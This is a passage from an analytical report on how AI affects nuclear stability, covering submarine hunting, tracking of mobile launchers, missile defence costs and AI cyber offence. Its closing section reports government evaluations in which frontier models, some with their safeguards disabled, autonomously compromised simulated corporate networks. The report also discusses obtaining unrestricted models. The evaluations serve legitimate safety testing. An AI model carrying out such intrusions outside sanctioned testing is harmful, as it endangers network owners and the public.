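| 1 km | 1.2 million | 12 million |
| 6 km | 32,000 | 320,000 |
| 10 km | 11,500 | 115,000 |
| 30 km | 1,300 | 13,000 |
| 60 km | 320 | 3,200 |

Doubling the range of each sensor cuts the number needed to cover an area to a quarter, so even a gradual improvement in sonar software could save a lot of money. Placing the sensors across a narrow strait can save far more. A line across the Miyako Strait would need only 13 sensors with a 10-kilometre range, although a navy would also want spares and some way to follow whatever crossed the line.

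Drones could carry sensors into waters where nobody can install fixed ones. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* suggests that AI could eventually coordinate swarms that find and follow missile submarines. AI would help each drone to navigate, avoid fishing nets and decide which contacts to pursue. But *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) argues that cheap drones will have short detection ranges whatever sensors they carry, and batteries limit how long they can follow anything. Chinese engineers calculated that a large American drone design, refitted with a better power source, could travel 560 kilometres at 19 kilometres an hour, or 2,780 kilometres at about half that speed. The slower journey would last 12 days, while submarine patrols can last months.

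The drones would therefore have to work in relays. Stefanick assumes that each could signal to a replacement up to 10 kilometres away, and finds that covering 10 million square kilometres would take about 100,000 drones on station, plus many more in transit or repair. The signals might also alert the submarine. By comparison, American naval oceanographers aim to deploy just over 50 gliders worldwide, according to Strachan (2026) in *From CONOPS to Kill Chains*. These slow drones gather data for forecasts of underwater conditions. The US Navy's largest underwater drone, the Orca, is about five years late.

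### The dispute over transparent oceans

In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (*International Security*, 2026), Sanchez reviews the technologies most often expected to expose missile submarines. Sanchez finds that only one, AI processing of passive sonar, can improve detection, and that the improvement is incremental. Sanchez thinks a threat to these submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades.

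The research uses order-of-magnitude estimates to assess each technology. These estimates cannot settle a close case, but they can show that a technology is 100 or 1,000 times too weak. In *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, a talk on the research, Sanchez explains why most of the candidates fail. Quantum sensors and advanced acoustic sensors do not address what currently limits detection. Space-based sensors and lidar would need improvements far beyond what is plausible in the foreseeable future.

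The conclusion about AI is less certain than the others because it relies on unclassified research. A navy that found a much better algorithm would have strong reason to keep it secret, and secrecy led outsiders to underestimate American submarine tracking during the Cold War. Published results can also go out of date quickly. The physical objections to lidar and magnetic sensing do not depend on how good the software is.

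In *AI below the waterline* (Brookings, September 2026), Bruce Jones and David Victor similarly conclude that physics keeps the seas far from transparent "for now". According to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026), they argue that underwater physics sharply limits AI-driven "kill webs", networks that would connect many sensors and weapons. On land such a network can use radio, but underwater it has to rely mostly on sound, which carries little data and can reveal the sender. Stefanick and Jones belong to the same Brookings centre, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected studies would be.

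The US Navy tested AI sonar in July 2026, during the multinational RIMPAC exercise near Hawaii. Helicopters dropped sonobuoys, floating sensors that transmit underwater sounds by radio, and Lockheed Martin's SensorMAX software helped the crews identify targets. When there was an unfamiliar sound, operators on the ground labelled it, retrained the model and sent an update to the helicopter. The company claims that retraining took less than five minutes and that a crew could monitor eight sonobuoys at once, twice as many as before (Peck, 2026, *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter*).

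If the claims are right, making a sound new to the software would not protect a submarine from identification for long, which would be a real advance. But Lockheed's account gives no detection range or false-alarm rate, and the operators still needed a sound that they could label. Following a missile submarine for weeks in the open ocean is also much harder than helping a helicopter crew during an exercise.

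China has the most openly ambitious programme. The political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026) told a US congressional commission that China's Transparent Oceans strategy and its underwater drones show the ambition to challenge American submarines, but not yet the capacity. He thought China could easily take the lead in fielding new undersea technology, because it has more industrial capacity and tolerates imperfect systems. In 2017 Chinese state media announced a plan to spend about $300 million over five years on an underwater surveillance network in the South and East China Seas. Chinese scientists have also proposed a lidar satellite, Guanlan, as a step towards making the ocean transparent down to roughly the thermocline, the layer where temperature falls quickly with depth.

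In *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* (O'Connor, 2026), Jones says China is also conducting huge surveys of the western Pacific seabed, which would help it plan undersea warfare. But China's fixed sensors are so far mostly near its own coast, so they threaten American attack submarines hunting Chinese submarines more than they threaten American missile submarines in the middle of the Pacific.

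Those who expect the oceans to become transparent put more weight on combining data than on any single sensor. An essay from City St George's, republished by Asia Times, argues that AI could combine several weak clues into one confident detection, and could learn submarines' habits well enough to predict where they will go. Combining clues is the best argument for transparency, because a faint sound, a magnetic anomaly and a possible wake in the same place are far more convincing together than any of them alone. But it works only if several sensors are close enough to register something at about the same time, and in the open ocean there would usually be none in range.

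In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the blogger pimpale argues that an attacker with a large lead in AI could overcome countermeasures faster than the defender could invent them, and estimates that a breakout would take two to five years. OpenAI has sketched a scenario in which AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. Faster research could shorten the wait for better sensors, but the attacker would still have to build thousands of them, place them in the ocean and keep them working, all in view of a rival that could respond. The Hoover Institution expects any revolution in submarine operations to come in the late 2030s and 2040s. America's new Columbia-class missile submarines are due to serve until 2080, well beyond the twenty years or so that Stefanick's forecast covers in detail.

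### How defenders can respond

The oldest response is to make submarines quieter, by mounting machinery so it does not shake the hull and by redesigning propellers. A boat that is already quieter than the surrounding sea gains little from further quieting. Stefanick expects maintenance to matter more than new designs over the next twenty years.

Russia and China also keep their missile submarines in bastions, areas near home that aircraft, ships, mines and seabed sensors can defend. A bastion gives the attacker less water to search but makes the search more dangerous. Suppose a hunter needs 60 days on average to find a missile submarine, and the defender's sensors need 20 days on average to find the hunter. If both searches are random, the defender finds the hunter first three times out of four. A missile submarine can also pass over friendly sensors to expose any vessel following it.

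AI may help the defender more than the attacker in bastions. Fixed sensors can record the same stretch of sea for years, which provides good training data, and cables can carry the data ashore. Drones can recharge nearby. Stefanick concludes that new technology will probably protect missile submarines sooner and more cheaply than it threatens them. The argument is persuasive for bastions, but defending them requires ships and aircraft that the defender then cannot use elsewhere.

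Decoys give the attacker false targets to investigate. The simplest plays a recording of a real submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. The Russian design bureau Rubin advertises a more elaborate one, a drone called Surrogat with a range of about 1,400 kilometres. It is meant to imitate a submarine and lure hunters away, but outsiders cannot confirm that it works. Generative AI could make fake sounds more varied. TechRadar's *Could AI soon make dozens of billion-dollar nuclear stealth attack submarines* lists other possible countermeasures, including noise that resembles natural sea sounds and cyberattacks that corrupt the detection software.

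### Which fleets are most exposed

American missile submarines are the hardest to find. They are probably the quietest in the world, and they have direct access to tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. Stefanick calls them essentially invulnerable at sea.

Russia's newer Borei-class boats may be nearly as quiet as American ones. They patrol mostly in the Barents and Kara Seas and the Sea of Okhotsk, where Russia can defend them. When Finland joined NATO, the alliance came within 200 kilometres of some of the submarines' most sensitive bases. Finland now allows American surveillance flights over its territory.

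China's boats are probably more exposed. In 2009 American naval intelligence judged China's Jin class easier to detect than Russia's older Akula attack submarines, although Chinese sources say that later versions are quieter. James Fanell, a retired US naval intelligence officer, told Congress in 2018 that Chinese boats were quiet enough that the US Navy could not be sure of finding them once a crisis had begun. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* says the boats would have to leave home waters through narrow straits for their missiles to reach the whole of the United States. It also notes that China's truck-mounted missiles can already reach those targets, so losing the submarines would not disarm China.

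An advance in detection that posed little danger to the United States might greatly alarm a nuclear power with a smaller submarine fleet. Britain and France each have four missile submarines and normally keep at least one at sea, so an attacker might have only one boat to find. Britain has no nuclear weapons besides those on its submarines. Its submarines are very quiet, though, and in 2009 one of them collided with a French missile submarine in the Atlantic. India's force is newer and smaller. A diesel-electric missile submarine such as North Korea's Hero Kim Kun Ok must regularly draw in air to recharge its batteries, which gives hunters a chance to spot it.

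### Proposals to limit tracking

Since the Cold War, some arms-control specialists have proposed submarine sanctuaries, areas where rivals would agree not to hunt a country's missile submarines. A narrower agreement could ban the trailing of missile submarines but allow other anti-submarine operations. Either agreement, if both sides kept to it, would reduce the fear that a surprise attack at sea might succeed.

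The main difficulty is that attack submarines and missile submarines use the same waters. In a war over Taiwan, the United States would want to sink Chinese attack submarines, and its crews might hit a missile submarine by mistake or convince Beijing that they were hunting one. The political scientist David Logan, whom Stefanick cites, suggests that Washington might have to give up some conventional advantage to reduce this nuclear risk, for instance by limiting operations against Chinese missile submarines. Fanell, by contrast, wants the US Navy to follow every Chinese missile submarine on patrol closely enough to sink it before it can launch at the United States.

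A sanctuary could also make cheating more rewarding. If China confined its missile submarines to 300,000 square kilometres, an attacker would need about 1,150 sensors with a 10-kilometre range instead of 11,500. China would have to rely on its own patrols to find secretly installed sensors, and to prove a violation it might have to reveal how well it could detect foreign submarines. Even without a treaty, the United States could order its submarines to stop trailing Chinese ones, but China would have trouble telling whether they had stopped or had become harder to hear.

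## Tracking mobile missile launchers and intercepting missiles

Russia and China carry some of their nuclear missiles on large trucks, which crews can drive out of base and hide in a crisis. The trucks have little armour, so their safety depends on an attacker not knowing where they are. Sam Winter-Levy, who studies AI and national security at the Carnegie Endowment, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the United States has no such trucks because Americans would not accept nuclear missiles being driven around their cities.

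Better tracking of these launchers (p in the retaliation formula) and better missile defences (q) each make the other more threatening, because after a successful first strike the defences have fewer missiles to intercept.

### Watching roads from space

Satellite cameras need daylight and a fairly clear sky. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, estimate that both conditions hold about 30 per cent of the time over land, so an attacker who wanted to follow a launcher would need radar. Synthetic aperture radar can produce an image detailed enough to show a parked truck. A second radar technique detects movement, because the echo from a vehicle driving towards or away from the satellite has a different frequency from the echo of the ground around it. The difference is tiny, since the launcher may be travelling at 20 kilometres an hour while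 the satellite passes over the ground at about 24,000.

Radio can also give a launcher away. If it transmits, several satellites can pick up the signal and work out where it came from.

AI would mostly help by analyzing this data. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States probably already collects more images and intercepted signals than its analysts can review. It should also have good material for training software, since China parades its launchers through Beijing. A program could check every long trailer in a province each night and pass the few suspicious ones to an analyst.

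Some analysts think the side searching for mobile launchers is gaining the advantage. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), published by the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, argued that advanced technology was giving the United States and others a growing ability to attack mobile nuclear forces. The Cipher Brief's *The Future of Intelligence Space Assets* goes further and describes radar, cameras and AI together as constant, almost real-time surveillance of the globe. But software can only analyze the images that satellites take. How often a satellite passes over a given place depends on the satellites' orbits and number, which better software doesn't change.

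### How far a launcher can get

Suppose a satellite spots a launcher and then moves out of range. By the time a weapon arrives, the launcher could be anywhere in a circle around that spot:

**radius of the circle = launcher speed × (time since the last sighting + flight time of the weapon)**

*Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (Li, 2007) reports that a missile fired from an American submarine 4,000 kilometres away takes 14 minutes to reach its target, and that China had an average of 0.17 kilometres of standard road per square kilometre. It also reports that a 100-kiloton warhead destroys a launcher up to 2.875 kilometres away, so each warhead covers 5.75 kilometres of road.

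The table uses these figures for a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour, the speed limit on China's lowest class of standard road in flat country. The delays of 7 and 36 minutes are the average waits for an image from constellations of 21 and nine radar satellites, respectively, as given in the US Congressional Budget Office's *Alternatives for Military Space Radar* (2007).

| Time since last sighting | Radius of circle | Area of circle | Warheads needed to cover its roads |
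|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 9 km | 270 km² | 8 |
| 7 minutes | 14 km | 620 km² | 18 |
| 36 minutes | 33 km | 3,500 km² | 103 |

The area where a launcher could be grows with the square of the time since it was last seen, so old sightings are nearly useless. To attack 100 launchers, an attacker would need about 800 warheads if it could see all of them at the moment of firing. With sightings 36 minutes old, it would need 10,300, more than twice the number that all nuclear powers have deployed. These figures somewhat overstate the warheads needed, because roads bend and a launcher rarely gets 33 kilometres away in 50 minutes at that speed. In an area with a very dense road network, however, the attacker would need about twice as many.

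Li assumed that China would have about 20 of these missiles and concluded that none could be counted on to survive if the United States knew where they all were at the start. Even if the launchers drove at 90 kilometres an hour through a dense road network, destroying them would take about 1,600 warheads, and American submarines then carried 1,632 of the 100-kiloton type. A small force therefore has to stay hidden, because moving does little to protect launchers that the enemy can see.

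AI might shrink the area to attack by predicting where a launcher will go, since a 56-tonne vehicle cannot use every road and bridge. Winter-Levy thinks AI could cut this area by orders of magnitude. Sending a missile new coordinates in flight would cut it further. But Fetter and Sankaran report that the United States has not given its nuclear missiles the ability to receive them, for fear that an enemy could interfere with the signal or divert the warhead. American ballistic warheads also cannot manoeuvre once released, about ten minutes into the flight. Changing this would take a large new missile programme, which Russia and China would notice.

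### How many satellites tracking needs

CBO simulated constellations of large radar satellites and fitted a curve to the results. For images with a resolution of 1 metre, at latitudes up to 60 degrees:

**share of time a place is in view = 1 − e^(−0.0158 × number of satellites)**

With 21 satellites, at least one can image a given place about 28 per cent of the time. Raising that to 75 per cent takes 88 satellites, and 90 per cent takes about 150. By the same formula, 99 per cent would take about 290, which would still leave an average of one launcher in 100 out of view at any moment. CBO judged that the constellations whose costs it estimated, with at most 21 satellites, could detect individual vehicles but would be impractical for tracking them.

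MacDonald's 2021 MIT doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, simulated both tracking mobile launchers and attacking them. Tracking required 50 or more satellites, depending on the conditions, and cost a few hundred billion dollars. An attacker can tolerate some gaps in coverage if it has enough warheads to strike the larger areas that launchers could have reached during those gaps. This may be why the minimum is lower than the number of satellites needed for a nearly unbroken view.

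CBO's figures also give a rough idea of how far AI could reduce the number of satellites an attacker needs. Keeping a place in view 75 per cent of the time takes 300 satellites at a resolution of 0.1 metres and 88 at 1 metre. A launcher 18 metres long and 2.5 metres wide fills about 4,500 pixels at the finer resolution, but only 45 at the coarser one. If software could reliably recognise a launcher from those 45 pixels, the attacker would need about 70 per cent fewer satellites, although the place would still be out of view for a quarter of the time.

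Satellites are also getting cheaper. The satellites CBO considered cost about $1 billion each, while the Finnish company ICEYE builds small radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that each small satellite can survey only about a hundredth as much ground, so small satellites provide one to two times as much coverage per dollar. Their bigger advantage is that hundreds or thousands of them would leave shorter gaps between observations.

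### How crews stay hidden

A launcher can hide from radar while driving down an ordinary street. Li calculates that a row of three-storey buildings 3 metres from the launcher blocks the radar's view unless the satellite is more than 51 degrees above the horizon. Radar that detects movement also cannot detect a launcher almost directly below it, so the chance of spotting one is roughly one in four, and almost zero on a road lined with trees.

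The same radar loses any vehicle that drives at right angles to its line of sight, because the vehicle is then moving neither towards the satellite nor away from it. This happens briefly at almost every turn. If a launcher turns at a busy junction, the radar may be unable to distinguish it from other vehicles afterwards.

Putting a boxy cover with slightly tilted sides on the launcher would reflect the radar beam away from the satellite. Each satellite could then detect the launcher only at shorter range, so the attacker would need more satellites. In Li's model, 21 satellites are enough against an ordinary launcher. The number rises to 50 if the launcher's radar reflection is cut to a fifth, to 200 if it is cut to a fiftieth, and to 2,139 if it is cut to a thousandth, the theoretical limit. Li considered such numbers too costly in 2007. They seem more feasible now that SpaceX has thousands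 of communications satellites in orbit, though a radar satellite like those in Li's model would be much larger and more expensive.

Many of the hider's other options are cheap. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official who joined Winter-Levy on 80,000 Hours, mentioned netting over roads, tunnels, decoy vehicles and short drives timed to avoid observation. Satellites follow predictable orbits, so crews can often move between passes. Crews can also jam the radar and receive orders by landline or in very short radio bursts. In a crisis the hider could also shoot down satellites, although this might start the war it was meant to prevent. MacDonald found that cheap or already available countermeasures could defeat radar tracking, and concluded that radar satellites were unlikely to upset strategic stability in this way.

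An even better trick is to disguise the launcher as an ordinary vehicle. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a missile truck that looked identical to a common semi-trailer lorry, hundreds of thousands of which were on Soviet roads. Image recognition would do little to find such a vehicle, though its guards might still give it away. Fetter and Sankaran point out that a country can also keep its best tricks out of peacetime exercises, so an attacker would have to rely on software that had never been used against them.

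Surveillance can make a crisis worse even if it falls well short of continuous tracking. Launchers are most vulnerable before they leave their bases. An attacker who saw crews preparing to leave might strike before they could, so the crews' commanders would want to send them out early. According to Li, Chinese leaders can store warheads separately and bring them out only when needed, as long as they trust their launchers to stay hidden. If American claims about tracking destroyed that trust, they might send the launchers out with live warheads on board, which would increase the risk of accidents.

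### Fog-of-war machines

AI can also help the side that is hiding. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026), a RAND report, urges the US military to look for ways to use AI in deception. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable*, the report calls the software for this "fog of war machines". Such a program would direct swarms of decoys, time real movements to fall between satellite passes and generate fake radio traffic. It would sometimes deliberately reveal real forces to add to the confusion.

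The idea that armed forces could plant signs of forgery in their genuine radio traffic dates from at least 2019, when it appeared in a War on the Rocks article. This would leave an enemy with few clean examples of real signals for training software to detect fakes. Generative AI has since made convincing fakes much easier to produce. Opinio Juris' *Symposium on International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2026) reports that military uses of generative AI already include faking text and audio communications.

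If a country with 100 launchers builds nine decoys for each, an attacker who cannot tell them apart has 1,000 targets and, at eight warheads per target, would need 8,000 warheads. Software that correctly labels 90 per cent of the launchers and 90 per cent of the decoys would identify 90 launchers and mistake 90 decoys for launchers. The attacker would then need only 1,440 warheads, but ten launchers would escape. The attacker could set the software to label more targets as launchers, which would catch more of the real ones but also use more warheads on decoys.

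The RAND report also argues that combining data from many sensors is "NP-hard", so no amount of computing power guarantees an answer in time. No known method always finds the exact best answer to an NP-hard problem without the work growing explosively as the problem gets bigger. For example, if ten similar trucks enter a tunnel and ten come out, there are 3.6 million ways to match the two groups. If the trucks then pass through a second tunnel, there are 13 trillion ways to match all three sightings.

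Computers can quickly find the exact best match between two sets of sightings, using a method published in the 1950s. With three or more sets, the general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method finds the exact best answer quickly in every case. This does not show that tracking is impractical, because tracking programs have long used approximations that are good enough. Assigning interceptors to incoming missiles is also NP-hard, and few people would call missile defence hopeless for that reason.

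RAND's better argument is that even a superintelligent AI cannot analyse information it does not have, however much computing power it uses. If a decoy and a launcher look the same to every sensor, nobody can tell them apart. But such a decoy is difficult to make, because it has to match the launcher's shape, heat, radio signals and movements all at once. An earlier RAND study found that tricks designed specifically to hide objects from AI are hard to use outside the laboratory, and that combining several types of sensor makes them even less effective. It also found that simpler tricks are often cheaper and more effective.

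Overall, the side hiding its launchers seems to have the advantage if the attacker must find nearly all of them. The attacker would be in a much stronger position if it could tolerate missing ten, which missile defenses might make possible by intercepting the missiles those launchers fire.

### Golden Dome

President Trump ordered a missile shield for the whole United States in January 2025, a week after returning to office. He soon renamed it Golden Dome, partly to distinguish it from Israel's Iron Dome, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*. Iron Dome has the far easier job of protecting small areas from short-range rockets. Lalwani thinks existing American defences would probably stop a single intercontinental missile but would have a much lower success rate against a barrage.

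The most ambitious part of the plan is a layer of armed satellites that would hit missiles in the first three to five minutes of flight, while their engines are still burning. A missile is easy to see then and has not yet released its warheads and decoys. The satellites must orbit low to reach it in time, but at that height they circle the Earth about every hour and a half, so at any moment nearly all of them are too far from a given launch to intercept the missile. CBO's design has 7,800 armed satellites and could engage only ten missiles at once, according to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. Drag from the thin upper atmosphere could bring the satellites down within about five years, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, so the United States would have to launch around 1,560 replacements a year.

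In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that Golden Dome would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years, with the space layer accounting for 60 per cent. Trump had promised it for $175 billion. The general in charge of the programme has said that outside estimates simply multiply the cost of older systems, according to NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, gives a range of $250 billion to $2.4 trillion in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*. The range is so wide mostly because the government has said little about what it will build.

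Trump wants the shield working by 2028, according to The Washington Times (2026). Congress provided about $25 billion in 2025, and the Pentagon has asked for another $17 billion, according to *CBO Tells Merkley*, published by Senator Merkley's office. Washington Technology's *Golden Dome plan would cost $1.2 trillion, CBO finds* (2026) reports that the administration plans to spend $79 billion over five years from the main Golden Dome account. That is roughly a ninth of what CBO expects it would cost to acquire the space layer alone. The Space Force has signed 20 agreements with 12 companies, worth up to $3.2 billion, to develop prototype space interceptors, but MeriTalk reported in May that it was unclear whether the final system would include space interceptors. The United States is therefore very unlikely to have anything like CBO's design by 2028.

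### What AI adds to missile defence

Once its engines stop, a long-range missile releases its warheads, which coast through space for most of the flight. With no air to slow it down, a light decoy balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. A defender who cannot tell them apart must shoot at both. Machine learning could combine small differences in heat, radar echo and motion to pick out the warhead.

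The software would need examples to learn from, and the other side controls most of them. China has fired only three test missiles into the Pacific, most recently in July 2026, according to Perry World House. Winter-Levy notes that a country expecting its tests to be watched can also change how its warheads and decoys behave, so that the watcher trains its software on misleading data.

AI could also help decide which interceptors to fire at which targets, and when. Air University's *COTS and Space-Based Missile Defense* puts the chance of success for each of America's existing ground-based interceptors at 58 per cent, so the defender must fire four at a target to have a 97 per cent chance of destroying it. If the defender could fire one at a time, up to four times, and stop after a hit, it would have the same chance of success but use an average of 1.7 interceptors. Faster software would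 help, but the incoming missile's whole flight takes about half an hour, and each interceptor needs several minutes to reach its target.

### When defence becomes affordable

In missile defence, the cost-exchange ratio compares the cost of stopping a missile with the cost of the missile. Suppose an attacking missile costs $100 million and carries one warhead and nine decoys, and an interceptor costs $50 million. These prices are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. Suppose also that the defender fires all its interceptors at once and that each succeeds or fails independently.

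| Defender's technology | Objects fired at | Shots at each | Cost of defence | Cost-exchange ratio | Warheads stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot recognise decoys | 10 | 4 | $2,000 million | 20 to 1 | 97% |
| AI rejects 8 of 9 decoys, and 1 warhead in 10 by mistake | 1.9 on average | 4 | $380 million | 3.8 to 1 | 87% |
| Recognises every decoy | 1 | 4 | $200 million | 2 to 1 | 97% |
| Also has interceptors that hit 85% of the time | 1 | 2 | $100 million | 1 to 1 | 98% |
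| Also pays half as much for each interceptor | 1 | 2 | $50 million | 0.5 to 1 | 98% |

Recognising decoys makes by far the biggest difference to missile interception, and it is also where AI can help most. But imperfect software lets more warheads through than no software, because the defender doesn't shoot at warheads the software mistakes for decoys. The attacker can also add more decoys, which usually cost much less than interceptors. Firing four interceptors at a warhead is no better than firing one if they all share the same fault.

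Between countries with equal budgets, defence becomes affordable when the ratio of defensive to offensive costs falls below 1 to 1. A richer country can afford a worse ratio. Winter-Levy puts the American economy at about 15 times the size of Russia's, so the United States could sustain a ratio of 2 to 1 against Russia if it cared enough. It could sustain a far worse ratio against North Korea, but China could probably match much of American spending.

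CBO's space layer is far from affordable by this measure. It would cost about $720 billion and engage ten missiles at once, or $72 billion per missile. Even if a new missile and its silo cost the attacker $500 million, the ratio would be 144 to 1. This somewhat overstates the defender's disadvantage, because the satellites could engage more missiles if the attacker spread out the launches, and one hit would destroy all of a missile's warheads. Some people expect AI-driven research to make interceptors much cheaper, but a tenfold cut would still leave the ratio at about 14 to 1.

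All these ratios assume that the attacker can keep adding missiles, which a country that has just suffered a first strike cannot do.

### Russian and Chinese responses

Russia and China called Golden Dome deeply destabilising in a joint statement in May 2025, and Chinese officials have urged Washington to abandon it. Russia had been preparing for better American defences long before then. In March 2018, Vladimir Putin presented new nuclear weapons that he described as an answer to the defences the United States had built since leaving the ABM Treaty.

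Russia's Avangard is a glide vehicle. After a rocket launches it, it glides through the upper atmosphere and can change course. China is developing glide vehicles too. Fetter and Sankaran think both countries probably want them mainly to get past missile defences. The vehicles fly 40 to 50 kilometres up, and the interceptors that now defend the United States cannot hit anything below 100 kilometres. Fetter and Sankaran consider this stabilising, because a country that is sure its retaliation would arrive has less reason to build more missiles. Space interceptors would weaken that assurance, since they could hit the rocket before it released the glider.

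Another of the Russian weapons, Poseidon, is a nuclear-powered torpedo that would avoid missile defences entirely. A country could also smuggle a bomb into an enemy port, as Winter-Levy points out, so even perfect missile defences would not rule out retaliation.

Supporters of limited missile defence argue that it would be stabilising because it could stop a missile launched by accident, or a small attack by North Korea, without threatening Russia's ability to retaliate with hundreds of warheads. It would also make it harder for a country losing a conventional war to fire one or two nuclear weapons as a warning. The defender would then be under less pressure to destroy the enemy's launchers first.

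This argument is stronger for Russia than for China. Suppose a country has 100 single-warhead missiles and its adversary's missile defense can stop ten. If the country fires all 100, 90 get through and the defense makes little difference. If a first strike has already destroyed 90, the defense may stop all ten that remain. The country therefore has to judge the defense together with the attacker's ability to find its launchers, and it will probably assume the worst about both. CBO acknowledges that the strategic effect of the system whose cost it estimated is unclear, because it depends on how capable an adversary believes the system is and how the adversary responds.

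A missile defense system that protected only missile bases and command posts would cause less alarm, since it would make retaliation more certain and leave cities exposed. For this reason, the ABM Treaty allowed each superpower to defend one missile field. Golden Dome, by contrast, is meant to cover the whole United States.

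## AI that attacks computer networks

Network attack is the clearest case of one military use of AI advancing faster than the others. An AI model that can break into networks needs little more than computers to run on, so an attacker can use a better model almost as soon as it exists. Finding submarines, by contrast, also requires sensors in the sea, and missile defense requires satellites and interceptors. A model's ability to break into networks also builds on ordinary programming skill, which AI companies have strong commercial reasons to improve.

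### The British tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model tries to take over without human help. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. Nobody defends the network during the attack, and the model faces no penalty for setting off alarms.

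In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. It failed on Cooling Tower, a range that imitates a network running industrial equipment, although it got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network. A month later, a newer version solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

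The institute then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no way in that its builders had left deliberately, so a model had to discover one they did not know about. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved the range in every run they completed.

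*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but typically took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. These results do not prove that GPT-6.2 Astra always succeeds, since a model that succeeded 78 per cent of the time would have about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. Even a 78 per cent success rate would be remarkable at a median cost of $168, however.

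Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the fullest account of the test conditions, which helped the models. Zero Energy had automated security controls, but no security team was watching, so nobody knows whether the models could have escaped notice. The network was smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup error also let the models start with more access to internal systems than the institute had intended, although they had no passwords. However, the institute calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models can probably do more than this range required.

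For the tests in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI also switched off the safeguards that restrict hacking help in the public versions. Those safeguards matter a great deal for ordinary crime but much less for nuclear stability, because a government planning to attack another government's networks would try to obtain a model without them, by agreement with the developer, by theft or by training its own.

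Another measure also points to fast progress. AISI estimates how long a task a model can complete with 80 per cent reliability, with length measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it put the doubling time for this length at 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised that to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At the old rate the length would nearly triple in a year, and at the new rate it would grow nearly sixfold. AISI warns that the measure predicts performance only roughly, because models do poorly on some tasks that people finish quickly.

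Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in a test on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the challenges rated hard, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

Countries without a leading AI company may not have to wait long for models that match today's best at attacking computer networks. In 2025, models that anyone can download were 6 to 10 months behind the best ones at this, and AISI later measured smaller gaps. AISI cautions that downloadable models may not match the best models' most recent jumps in ability. If they did within ten months, any government could have a model comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra before the end of 2027.

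### Finding flaws and fixing them

A model that finds flaws in software can also help its owner fix them. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in November 2026 that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, also reported that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks exploiting such flaws.

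Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, but AI had made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

These reports are consistent with each other if installing fixes is the slow step. A fix protects only the computers whose owners install it, and attackers can learn from it where the flaw was. A thousand fixes in a month therefore help an organisation that updates its machines overnight, but may leave one that takes a year more exposed. Armed forces have reason to install fixes slowly, because they need to test any change to a system that controls weapons.

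Attackers can also give AI more freedom than defenders can. An attacker usually loses little if a program makes a mistake on someone else's network, whereas a defender who lets a program alter a live network might shut it down. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that this imbalance will make AI-enabled attacks grow while automated defences struggle to keep up. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) adds that most stages of an attack used to need skilled people, which limited how many attacks anyone could attempt, and that AI loosens this limit.

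### When more effort begins to help the defender

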